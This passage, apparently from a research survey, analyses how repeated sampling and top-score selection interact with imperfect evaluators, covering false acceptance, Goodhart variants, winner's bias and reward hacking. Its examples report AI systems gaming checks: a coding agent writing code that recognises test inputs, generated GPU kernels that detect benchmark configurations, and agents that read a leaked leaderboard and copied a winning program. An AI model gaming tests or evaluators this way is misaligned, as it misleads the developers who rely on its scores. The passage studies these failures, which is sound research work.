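The formula assumes that samples for a given task are independent. Iyengar warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers break this assumption and could bias the predictions, especially for large N.

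### Why precision falls across a mixed set of tasks

The precision a/s does not depend on N. On a single task with fixed rates, a program accepted on the hundredth attempt is therefore as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the system finds a program to submit.

Across many tasks, however, precision usually does fall as N grows. Suppose that half the tasks are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.001), with t = 1 and f = 0.02 for both. The formula gives these results, as percentages of all tasks:

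| Samples per task | Correct submission | Wrong submission | No submission | Precision | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 1.5 | 73.5 | 94.4 | 23.6 |
| 5 | 47.9 | 5.7 | 46.4 | 89.3 | 42.1 |
| 10 | 49.4 | 10.1 | 40.5 | 83.1 | 39.4 |
| 100 | 51.1 | 42.9 | 6.0 | 54.4 | 8.2 |
| No limit | 51.4 | 48.6 | 0 | 51.4 | 2.8 |

Five samples are enough to produce an accepted program for 97% of the easy tasks. After that, almost all the sampling goes to hard tasks, where about 95% of accepted programs are wrong. Going from 10 samples to 100 adds fewer than two percentage points of correct submissions and almost 33 of wrong ones. Precision on each kind of task stays the same, but overall precision falls because hard tasks make up a growing share of the accepted programs.

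The share of tasks with a passing program rises from 27% to 94%, so anyone who saw only the test results would think the system was doing very well. Reported gains from repeated sampling can be misread in the same way. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues raised the share of issues with at least one passing patch from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The projects' tests both filtered the patches and measured success, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from correct patches.

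Real sets of tasks are mixed in this way. Iyengar reports that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly in 27% of its attempts on 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a second model helps less than it would if the models failed independently, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B would have brought a gain of five points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6.

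False acceptance rates also vary between tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests problems on the public tests and then on the full set of tests. For most problems, no wrong programs passed the public tests, but for a few, many did. Most problems remained unsolved at every budget tried, but success was still rising at the largest budget in the planning experiment. So although success has a ceiling wherever f is above zero, a system may use up its budget long before it gets near that ceiling.

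### When another sample stops paying

Whether to keep sampling depends on how much harm a wrong submission does. Suppose a correct submission is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c, and no submission is worth 0. In the example, going from one sample to 100 adds about 26 points of correct submissions and 41 points of wrong ones, so the expected value rises only if c is below 26/41, or about 0.63.

Taking somewhere between one and 100 samples is usually better than either extreme. The fifth sample adds about 1.6 correct submissions for each wrong one, the sixth adds 0.8, and the tenth adds only 0.1. If a wrong submission loses as much as a correct one gains (c = 1), it is best to stop after five samples. If c = 4, it is best to stop after three, and if c is above about 16.7, the first attempt is not worth making. At the break-even value of c = 0.63, one sample and 100 samples are each worth about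 0.24 per task, whereas six are worth 0.44.

A finite limit on attempts makes sense only because the task's difficulty is unknown and each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. In the example, the odds that a task is hard are even at the start, 2:1 after one rejection, and about 32:1 after five. If the difficulty were known, every attempt would be worth the same amount, a − cf(1 − p), however many earlier attempts had been rejected. The system should then continue until the evaluator accepts an attempt if this value is positive, and never start if it is negative.

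Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on real programs. As the evaluator, they used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. They judged correctness with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems. One HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also truncated each number to an integer. The function passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the additional ones.

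One study drew 200 samples from each model for each HumanEval problem, shuffled their order 1,000 times, and calculated the average reward for every limit up to 200 attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong program that passed the original tests received a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and with high enough penalties it was zero.

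The best limit on attempts was much higher for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, especially when errors did little harm, because their share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

The best limit on attempts in their theoretical model also depends heavily on the penalty for a wrong program. With values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and have a solve rate of 0.87, the rest have a solve rate of 0.13, and f is 0.25. The best limit is then three attempts if the penalty is 0.7, two if it is 1, and one if it is 2. If the penalty is below about 0.6, even a sample on a hard task is worth drawing, so there is no finite limit. Their finding that a few attempts are best even when computing is free therefore holds only if the penalty is fairly high.

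Once the evaluator has accepted a program, more samples for that task cannot improve the expected result under this selection rule. In simulations based on rates measured on CodeContests, Iyengar found that stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success while using 5% to 25% less of the budget. Using the leftover budget on unresolved tasks raised success by 0.56 points on average. However, this measure counts a wrong submission the same as no submission. The unresolved tasks tend to be the hard ones, so if a wrong submission is worse than none, it may be better to leave that budget unused.

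Choosing a limit from a measured curve also needs care, because the choice involves comparing every point on the curve. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) studied this problem for systems that submit the highest-scoring answer. For 100 questions and 64 possible limits, a standard design needed 192,000 answers to estimate the whole curve to within about three percentage points with 95% confidence, while their method needed 79,133.

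### Whether a weak model can catch a stronger one

Repeated sampling appeals to developers partly because many attempts by a cheap model may cost less than one by an expensive model. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct produced a passing patch for 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite issues. A single attempt by GPT-4o did so for 24.00%, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.70%, but each cost more than three times as much as the five DeepSeek attempts. The tests were again the only measure of success. If DeepSeek's passing patches were wrong more often than the other models', some or all of its lead of three to six points could disappear.

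Stroebl and colleagues argue that for some pairs of models, no number of attempts can close the gap in correctness. Their argument has two premises:

1. With a fixed evaluator, resampling cannot raise the weak model's accuracy above the average of its acceptance precision across tasks.
2. The strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than that average.

The first premise follows from the formula if the samples are independent and the system uses only the accept/reject verdict. A system that also compares the outputs of the accepted programs or writes further tests has more information, so this ceiling does not apply to it. With a proof checker that accepts no wrong answers, there is no ceiling for tasks that the weak model can sometimes solve.

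The average in the first premise must weight each task equally. Pooling all the passing programs would greatly overestimate the ceiling on accuracy, because most of them come from easy tasks. In the mixed example, 94% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, but accuracy can never exceed 51.4%.

The second premise is an empirical claim about particular models, which Stroebl and colleagues tested with at least 200 samples per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. On both benchmarks, passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and several models had accuracy ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. The estimates are least certain for the weakest models. Command Light, for example, produced no passing program for a substantial share of HumanEval problems, even with 1,000 samples per problem. Stroebl and colleagues therefore calculated bounds, setting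 precision on those problems to 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper.

They also removed problems with suspicious tests. On 28 MBPP+ problems, the extended tests rejected every program, from every model, that had passed the original tests, mainly because the test code failed on very large numbers. On another 29 MBPP+ problems and 14 HumanEval+ problems, some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This left 321 MBPP+ problems and 150 HumanEval+ problems, and they report that the exclusions for conflicting tests did not significantly change the results. Weak tests were still common in this reduced set, with the original tests' precision below 90% on 128 MBPP problems and 70 HumanEval problems.

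Stroebl and colleagues count any program that passes the extended tests as correct, and say that the gaps would only grow if some of these programs were wrong. That is likely but not guaranteed, because undetected errors would lower the strong model's accuracy as well as the weak model's ceiling. The extended tests can also be too strict. They fail some programs only for being slow, and one HumanEval problem does not specify whether an empty input should produce an empty list or an error. Stroebl and colleagues expect such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models similarly, but did not test this.

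The argument is sound wherever both premises hold. A weak model can still outperform a stronger one when the tests are good or the gap in ability is small, so the argument does not establish that cheap models cannot replace expensive ones in general. The measurements come from 2024 models on short problems, so they do not show which current pairs of models satisfy the second premise.

### Two error rates that can move in opposite directions

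Writers use "false positive rate" for both the false acceptance rate, P(accept | wrong), and P(wrong | accept), which is one minus the acceptance precision. In their main comparison, Stroebl and colleagues measured P(wrong | accept) and found that it was higher for weaker models.

Iyengar found that P(accept | wrong) was higher for stronger models. On HumanEval+, it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and across 17 models its rank correlation with single-attempt accuracy was 0.97. Across ten models on MBPP+, the correlation was 0.95, and the public CodeContests tests gave the same ordering. Iyengar describes this as replicating the correlation that Stroebl and colleagues reported, but the two correlations have opposite signs because they concern different quantities.

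Both findings can be true at once. Take a weak model that solves 10% of attempts and a strong one that solves 90%, and give them Iyengar's two extreme false acceptance rates, with t = 1:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate p | 10% | 90% |
| P(accept \| wrong) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Correct and accepted, share of samples | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong and accepted, share of samples | 1.35% | 3.1% |
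| P(wrong \| accept) | 11.9% | 3.3% |

The strong model's errors are about 20 times as likely to pass as the weaker model's, but it makes far fewer of them, so its accepted programs are more reliable. A likely reason its errors pass more often is that a strong model seldom makes obvious mistakes, and its subtler mistakes are harder to catch with a short test suite.

When an evaluator gives a score, a stronger model's wrong answers may pass more often because of where the developer sets the threshold. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 8B using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine, about what chance would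 give. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to reset, so developers who change the model need to measure the false acceptance rate again. A rate measured with a weaker model may be much too low.

### Trading false acceptances against extra samples

If an evaluator gives a score, raising the acceptance threshold lets fewer wrong programs through but also rejects more correct ones. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate for every possible threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this curve to work out how accuracy changes with compute when a system resamples until it accepts an answer. On a single task, accuracy is a/s and the average number of samples is 1/s, where s is the probability that a sample is accepted and a is the probability that it is both correct and accepted. The curve and the solve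 rate therefore determine both accuracy and compute.

For the hard task with p = 0.001, setting t = 1 and f = 0.02 gives an accuracy of 4.8%, and it takes an average of 48 samples to get a program that passes. A stricter threshold with t = 0.5 and f = 0.001 rejects half the correct programs but raises accuracy to 33%, and the average rises to about 667 samples. When correct programs are rare, a low false acceptance rate can be worth many false rejections, provided the system can keep drawing samples.

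With few samples, filtering can instead reduce the number of issues resolved. Iyengar examined a language model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, submitting only patches that passed the judge's threshold lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the system had no second attempt to replace them. The filter might still be worthwhile if wrong patches are harmful enough.

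Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the same shortfall in accuracy with *Youden's index*, J = t − f, a common summary of how well a test separates two groups. When nothing limits how far the selected answers may depart from the model's usual ones, their result is

shortfall = (1 − p)(1 − pJ/s)

Substituting the definitions of J and s reduces this to f(1 − p)/s, which is one minus the acceptance precision. For a given solve rate and acceptance probability s, a higher J means a smaller shortfall. But J alone is a poor guide when s also changes. In the hard task above, J is 0.98 for the lenient threshold and 0.499 for the strict one, but the strict threshold has about seven times the precision. The ratio t/f matters more than the difference t − f when correct programs are rare.

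Dorner and colleagues also show that, as the threshold rises and compute grows, accuracy approaches mp/(mp + 1 − p) if the ROC curve starts at the origin with slope m. This is the earlier ceiling with m in place of t/f. If some threshold accepts a few correct answers and no wrong ones, the system can reach 100% accuracy with finite compute. Under weak assumptions, they prove that resampling until acceptance beats choosing the highest-scoring answer from a batch with the same average compute, though both approach the same limit.

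Accuracy at low compute does not reveal this limit. A system that uses little compute accepts nearly everything, so its accuracy depends on the part of the ROC curve where f is close to 1. With a lot of compute, accuracy depends on the part near the origin, whose shape has little to do with the shape near 1. Dorner and colleagues prove that evaluators with identical accuracy up to some amount of compute can end up at 0% or 100% accuracy as compute grows. If the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as f rises, accuracy cannot fall with more compute, but it may stay flat or climb to 100%. They saw evaluators diverge in this way on a school mathematics problem with answers from Qwen3-1.7B.

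This result concerns evaluators whose threshold changes with the budget. With a fixed set of tests, t and f are constant, and a small labelled trial can estimate them. Iyengar used trials of 32 samples per task to predict success at up to 8,192 samples. With a simulated evaluator, the average error was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the same trials. On the real CodeContests tests, over several trial sizes, the errors were 2.1 points for Iyengar's method and 2.8 for the power law. The method therefore had a large advantage only when false acceptances kept success well below what a perfect evaluator would have allowed.

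### Asking the evaluator again

Running an evaluator several times and taking the majority verdict reduces its errors if they are independent. But a wrong program that passes a fixed, deterministic test will pass every time, so repeating the test changes neither t nor f.

Iyengar models the cases in between by giving each candidate its own probability q of passing a single check. A majority vote over many checks almost always accepts a candidate if q is above one half and rejects it if q is below. Repeated checks therefore reject more of the wrong candidates that pass occasionally, but also accept more of those that pass most of the time.

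Let T_k and F_k be the true and false acceptance rates for a majority of k checks. Compared with a single check, k checks lower the ceiling exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

This means voting has increased false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose 60% of wrong candidates pass each check with probability 0.75 and the rest pass with probability 0.05. A single check then accepts 47% of wrong candidates, and a majority vote over very many checks accepts 60%. Suppose also that 90% of correct candidates always pass and the others never do, so voting changes nothing for them. With a solve rate of 0.4, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

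Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts from eight language models acting as judges. The candidates came from Llama 3.1 70B, and each check used a judge chosen at random. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Increasing the number of checks from one to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and for correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved and measured success changed by 0.3 points at most.

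On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones when each answer was checked nine times. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions. Success improved by 1.2 points with four samples per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Repeating the checks with the same judges was therefore worthwhile on GPQA but not on the other set of questions.

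## Choosing the variant with the highest score

Many evaluators return a number instead of a verdict, such as the share of tests that a variant passes, its running time or its result on a benchmark. The simplest way to use this number is to generate N variants and keep the one with the highest score. If a system instead picks at random among accepted variants, its success rate on a task approaches a fixed ceiling, the acceptance precision, as it draws more samples. When it keeps the top scorer, however, extra variants can make the chosen variant better or worse, depending mostly on which variants get the very highest scores.

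### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation that makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and describes four mechanisms by which this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a score is quality plus error, so selecting high scores also selects large errors. Suppose a loop times 50 correct sorting functions once each on a busy machine and keeps the fastest. The selected function is probably faster than average, but it probably also ran when the machine was less busy. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

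*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range of scores where the usual relationship no longer holds. Most sorting functions that are quick on lists of 20 items are also reasonably quick on long ones. But the quickest on 20 items may be an insertion sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

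*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the system, not just select from what already exists. Careful developers tend to write reliable code and thorough tests, so projects with high test coverage (the share of code that the tests run) may have fewer bugs. If a loop adds tests that run the code without checking its output, coverage rises but the bugs remain, because the reliability came from the developers' care.

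*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the score. For example, a coding agent trained only to score well might find the test files and write a program that recognises their inputs. Such an agent can exploit any of the other three mechanisms.

The categories can overlap, and *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a case that fits two of them. A language model proposed programs for graphics processors, and a loop kept a new program only if it beat the current best on a set of test configurations. The search produced programs that detected those specific configurations, and 30% of the wins did not carry over to a configuration kept out of the search. This looks extremal, because the highest scores no longer indicated a generally fast program. It also looks adversarial, because the programs were fitted to the evaluator, although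 selection on the score was enough to produce them without any intent to cheat.

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the classification depends on whether the language model counts as an agent with its own goals, which the scores cannot be used to determine. This difficulty arises because the taxonomy defines adversarial Goodhart in terms of agents but regressional and extremal Goodhart in terms of statistics, as the forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* notes. The post also expresses doubt that Goodhart's original law was about regressional effects.

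### How much the winner's score overstates its quality

Regressional Goodhart causes winner's bias, and a simple model gives the size of the bias. In the model, each variant has a quality Q and a score S = Q + E, where Q and the error E are independent and standard normal (mean 0, variance 1).

1. The variances add, so S has variance 2 and standard deviation √2.
2. Let m be the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. The expected top score is √2 × m, or 2.18 for the best of 10 and 3.55 for the best of 100.
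3. Quality contributes half the variance of the score, so a variant with score s has expected quality s/2.
4. The winner's expected quality is therefore 1.09 for the best of 10 and 1.77 for the best of 100. The rest of its score is winner's bias, which here happens to equal the quality.

Going from 10 variants to 100 increases the overstatement from 1.09 to 1.77, but the winner's expected quality rises by the same amount. A growing gap between score and quality therefore doesn't show that selection is harmful. Further gains take many more variants, though, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 has an expected quality of only 2.29.

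Noisier scores reduce the expected gain from selection but don't make it negative. If the error has variance v, the winner's expected quality is m/√(1 + v), and the bias in its score is v times as large. With v = 4, the highest-scoring of 100 variants has an expected score of 5.61 and an expected quality of 1.12.

Decision analysts call winner's bias the *optimizer's curse*, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard normal error. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the alternative with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler published corrected simulation figures for this effect in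 2007 after a programming error, but the pattern remained.

Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. In the normal model above, this halves every score. The adjustment removes the bias from the reported number. It leaves the ranking unchanged if every score is equally noisy, but can change the winner if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with error variance 3 shrinks to 0.75, whereas a score of 2 with error variance 1 shrinks only to 1, so the variant with the lower original score is the better choice. If a loop skips the adjustment and compares later variants with the winner's inflated score, the bias carries over into the next round.

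### One exploit in a thousand variants

Now suppose that each variant has a one in 1,000 chance of being an evaluator exploit, with a score of 10 and a quality of −2. The other variants follow the normal model. An ordinary variant almost never scores 10, which is about seven standard deviations above its mean, so an exploit wins whenever the sample contains one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999^N. If q is the winner's expected quality without exploits, its expected quality with them is

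0.999^N × q − 2 × (1 − 0.999^N)

| Variants | Quality without exploits | Chance of an exploit | Score with exploits | Quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | 8.01 | −0.42 |

Expected quality peaks at about 1.43 with roughly 70 variants. With about 750 variants, the winner is no better on average than a variant picked at random, and with still more its expected quality approaches −2. The expected score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see it improve fastest as quality fell.

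Exploits make up 0.1% of variants at every N and barely affect average quality, but they decide the outcome because only the highest-scoring variant is kept. A small trial is unlikely to reveal them. A sample of 100 variants has a 90% chance of containing no exploits, and it takes about 3,000 variants to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

### Precision at the top of the scale

The same reasoning applies to any graded evaluator. Iyengar proves that as N grows, the probability that the top scorer is correct converges to the precision of the highest score that variants can reach. The proof groups scores into ordered bins. Let R(b) be the share of variants that score in bin b or lower. The best of N variants falls in bin b with probability R(b)^N − R(b − 1)^N, because all N must score in bin b or lower, but not all below it. Multiplying this by the precision within bin b and adding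 over the bins gives the probability that the winner is correct. R(b) = 1 for the highest bin that contains any variants, and R(b)^N tends to zero for every lower bin as N grows, so the probability that the winner comes from the highest bin tends to one. For continuous scores, the result holds only if precision settles to a limit as the score approaches its maximum.

Suppose that half of all variants get a low score, and 10% of these are correct. Another 49.9% get a middle score, with 80% correct, and 0.1% get the top score, with 5% correct. The highest-scoring variant is then correct 45% of the time with one variant, 79% with 10, 73% with 100 and 33% with 1,000, and the rate approaches 5% as the number of variants grows. If the system instead picked at random among all variants with a middle or top score, the rate would approach 80%. Using less of the information in the score can therefore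 give a better result when top scores are unreliable.

The variant with the highest score is often a reliable choice. Iyengar tested top-score selection on answers from Llama 3.1 70B using Weaver, a scorer that combines several weak evaluators. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct for 86% to 93% of problems as the number of answers rose from 4 to 64, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose the answer. On the science questions of GPQA, however, Weaver reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. On SWE-bench Verified, submitting the patch that a language-model judge scored highest beat every acceptance threshold Iyengar tried when there were at least two attempts per issue.

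These results are consistent because each depends on what share of the highest-scoring variants are correct. That share is hard to estimate. Iyengar's method overestimated success on SWE-bench Verified by 5 points when it used the measured tails of the score distribution, and underestimated it by 7 points when it used the tails of a normal distribution instead. A power law fitted to the pilot samples predicted top-score success better, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3.

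### When more selection makes the result worse

If a score's error is independent of quality and all variants come from the same source, choosing the highest score is on average at least as good as choosing at random. A variant is chosen if its quality plus its error exceeds the highest score among the others, and with those scores held fixed, higher quality never makes this less likely. In the exploit example, error is linked to quality. The worst variants have the largest errors, so selection does worse than chance.

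Stronger selection can give worse results than weaker selection even when scoring errors are independent of quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) mainly study the training of language models on learned rewards, but two of their theorems concern simple selection. Both assume that score = quality + error, with the two independent, and describe how the average quality of variants scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

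- If the error is heavy-tailed, and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, average quality falls back to that of all variants. Selection then gains nothing in the limit.
- If the error is light-tailed and quality has no upper bound, average quality rises without limit.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. The theorems use slightly stronger conditions. The light-tailed case requires the probability that the error exceeds t + 1, divided by the probability that it exceeds t, to tend to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition. For exponentially distributed errors, the ratio stays constant, so neither theorem covers them.

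A heavy tail matters because a very high score can come from high quality, a large error, or both. If large errors are much more common than comparably high quality, the error is the likelier explanation. Suppose quality is standard normal and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. Variants that score above 10 have an average quality of about 0.21, and those above 100 about 0.02. With standard normal errors, variants scoring above 10 would have an average quality of about 5.1, though there would be very few of them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the same additive model. Normal errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect, but errors with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's make the score and the goal negatively correlated among the highest scores.

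Whether a program's score can have such a tail depends on its units. The share of tests passed cannot exceed 100%, but a speed-up has no comparable limit. It is the old running time divided by the new one, so a timing fault that records almost no time produces an enormous score. Capping the speed-up removes the extreme values, but exploits that reach the cap still tie with the best legitimate variants. The share of top-scoring variants that are legitimate then depends on how many of each there are.

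Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two learned reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences and also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's results on random text were ambiguous. This is only partly reassuring, because the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably false in practice. They did not study test suites or benchmarks, whose errors have different causes.

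*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, contains the best-known early measurements of selection turning harmful. They optimised language models against learned reward models and found that performance on the true objective started to fall once a model had moved too far from its starting point. Their example of causal Goodhart is answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the reward, because the models of the time were too weak to do this. They warned against extrapolating to stronger models.

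### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A different approach is to ask which proxies are safe however hard a system optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies, which are rules that determine how an agent acts. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

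Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. The definition concerns what could happen and does not require intent.

Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, because the ignored room can never outweigh a difference in the other two. A reward that counts only one room, the attic, is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

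The example also applies to test suites. Suppose a program should have 100 equally valuable features, a variant can get any combination of them right, and the score counts the working features that have a test. The score is unhackable if only one feature lacks a test. It becomes hackable if two do, because a variant with 50 working features, all tested, scores higher than one with 51 working features, two of them untested. Two untested features are enough however many others are tested, so almost every real test suite is hackable in this sense.

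The condition is stricter still when policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A score can therefore rank individual variants correctly and still misrank the generators that produce them. For example, suppose three programs have scores of 0, 1 and 2 and qualities of 0, 1 and 10, so that the score ranks them correctly. A generator that always writes the middle program has an average score of 1 and an average quality of 1. One that writes the best program 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has an average score of 0.8 and an average quality of 4. A loop that selects prompts or agents by average score would keep the first generator, even though its average quality is lower.

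For any finite set of policies, there is some unhackable pair of rewards where neither is constant and the two don't rank all the policies identically. This theorem applies to a loop that compares a fixed list of variants, but it doesn't imply that the loop's particular test suite is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is too strict to use as a forecast. A proxy counts as hackable if even one reversal is possible, including one that no search would ever encounter. If the tests cover 98 of 100 features, a variant that passes them all has at least 98 working features, so the worst loss is two features. How much a developer loses depends on two things the definition doesn't measure, which variants the search generates and how far it pushes the score.

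### Evidence from two program searches

*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compares ways of generating transformations for training image classifiers. The paper selects candidates by a score taken after one pass through the training data, then measures the real outcome with a 20-pass training run. On the SVHN image set, the correlation between score and outcome across candidates was 0.76, and generation methods with higher average scores also tended to have better outcomes. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier, the correlation was −0.02, and brute-force search had the highest average selection score of the five methods but the lowest average outcome.

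The paper attributes the result to taking the top of thousands of noisy scores, which the language-model methods avoided by generating only 10 to 270 candidates. This explains the high scores better than the poor outcomes. If the score were pure noise, selecting on it would give outcomes at the average for brute-force candidates, and that average may have been lower than the one for language-model candidates. The paper notes that separating the two explanations would require retraining a random sample of the brute-force candidates.

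*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) gives a more direct test, because it varies the number of candidates while keeping their source fixed. Travis Smith, an independent researcher, had the language model GLM-4.7 write programs for *motif discovery*, which means finding the short DNA patterns that a particular protein binds to. A good program finds patterns that separate the sequences the protein binds from those it doesn't. The benchmarks measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen binding sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen non-binding one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

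During the search, programs received a proxy score based on 15 proteins. Afterwards, Smith scored the retained programs on a fuller benchmark of 53 proteins, with random stretches of the human genome as the non-binding sequences. Some programs came from loops in which an agent revised its code over many rounds. Others were *one-shot draws*, each written by a new agent that had not seen earlier attempts. The one-shot draws allow a test of selection without iteration.

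Smith had two pools of one-shot programs, each scored on both the proxy and the full benchmark. One pool had 114 programs from an elaborate prompt that prescribed the steps of the scientific method, and the other had 83 from a simpler prompt. For each pool and each number N, he simulated 5,000 draws of N programs and recorded the full benchmark score of the program with the highest proxy score in each draw. As N grew, the average benchmark score of the selected programs fell for the elaborate prompt, but rose and then levelled off for the simpler one.

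For most programs, the proxy and full-benchmark scores rose together, but the program with the highest proxy score in the elaborate-prompt pool, about 0.87, did badly on the full benchmark. Larger samples were more likely to include this program, and it was selected whenever it was included. The one-shot draw that scored highest on the full benchmark (0.876) had a proxy score of only 0.802, about half a standard deviation above the pool's average. This is the same pattern as in the exploit example, although nothing indicates that the failing program was a deliberate exploit of the evaluator.

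The 5,000 simulations make the curve smooth, but they reuse the same 114 programs, and one program accounts for the decline. The rate of such programs is therefore uncertain, since one in 114 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 5%. The contrast between the prompts is also weak evidence. If both produced such programs at a rate of one in 114, a pool of 83 would contain none about 48% of the time.

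The simpler prompt's pool had also lost some runs when Smith deleted a batch of 36, because a data leak had let two agents read the study's leaderboard and submit copies of an earlier winning program. The deletion was reasonable, since copies are not independent draws. But the copied strategy came from the run with the highest proxy score in the study, and that run's final program did poorly on the full benchmark. The pool therefore contains no programs with high proxy scores and poor benchmark results partly because of a deletion that an ordinary selection loop would not make.

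The iterated runs show the same divergence on a larger scale. In that highest-scoring run, the proxy score climbed to 1.019, while the benchmark score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the proxy must include something besides AUROC, possibly a speed bonus that appears in the evaluator's reports. Three evolutionary search systems that Smith ran on the task behaved similarly. Programs from the middle of a run did well on the benchmark, but final programs with proxy scores near 1 scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on it or returned no patterns.

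Iteration raised the proxy score. The best-performing loop gave the model only the problem, the interface, a baseline and its last attempt. Its top proxy score averaged 0.891, compared with an expected 0.846 for the best of 15 one-shot draws. On the full benchmark, that loop's best program scored 0.874, level with the best one-shot draw. Not every program with a high proxy score did badly on the full benchmark. The best program in the study scored 0.882 there and came from an evolutionary run whose proxy score peaked at 0.836. That success may have been luck, because programs from two repeats of the same set-up scored only 0.805 and 0.702.

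Smith preregistered the comparison of agent designs, with the peak proxy score as the main outcome, so the analysis of benchmark scores was not the study's primary test. The study has a single author and used one language model on one task. It shows that selection alone, without any feedback or revision, can pick a program that fails a fuller benchmark, but not how large a pool usually has to be before that happens.

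## Noise that builds up over rounds of selection

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of several variants, the score overstates the winner's quality. A selection loop repeats this choice every round and builds the next variants from the winner, so an early mistake affects every later round. This can happen even with an unbiased evaluator, whose scores for a variant would average out to its true quality over many runs.

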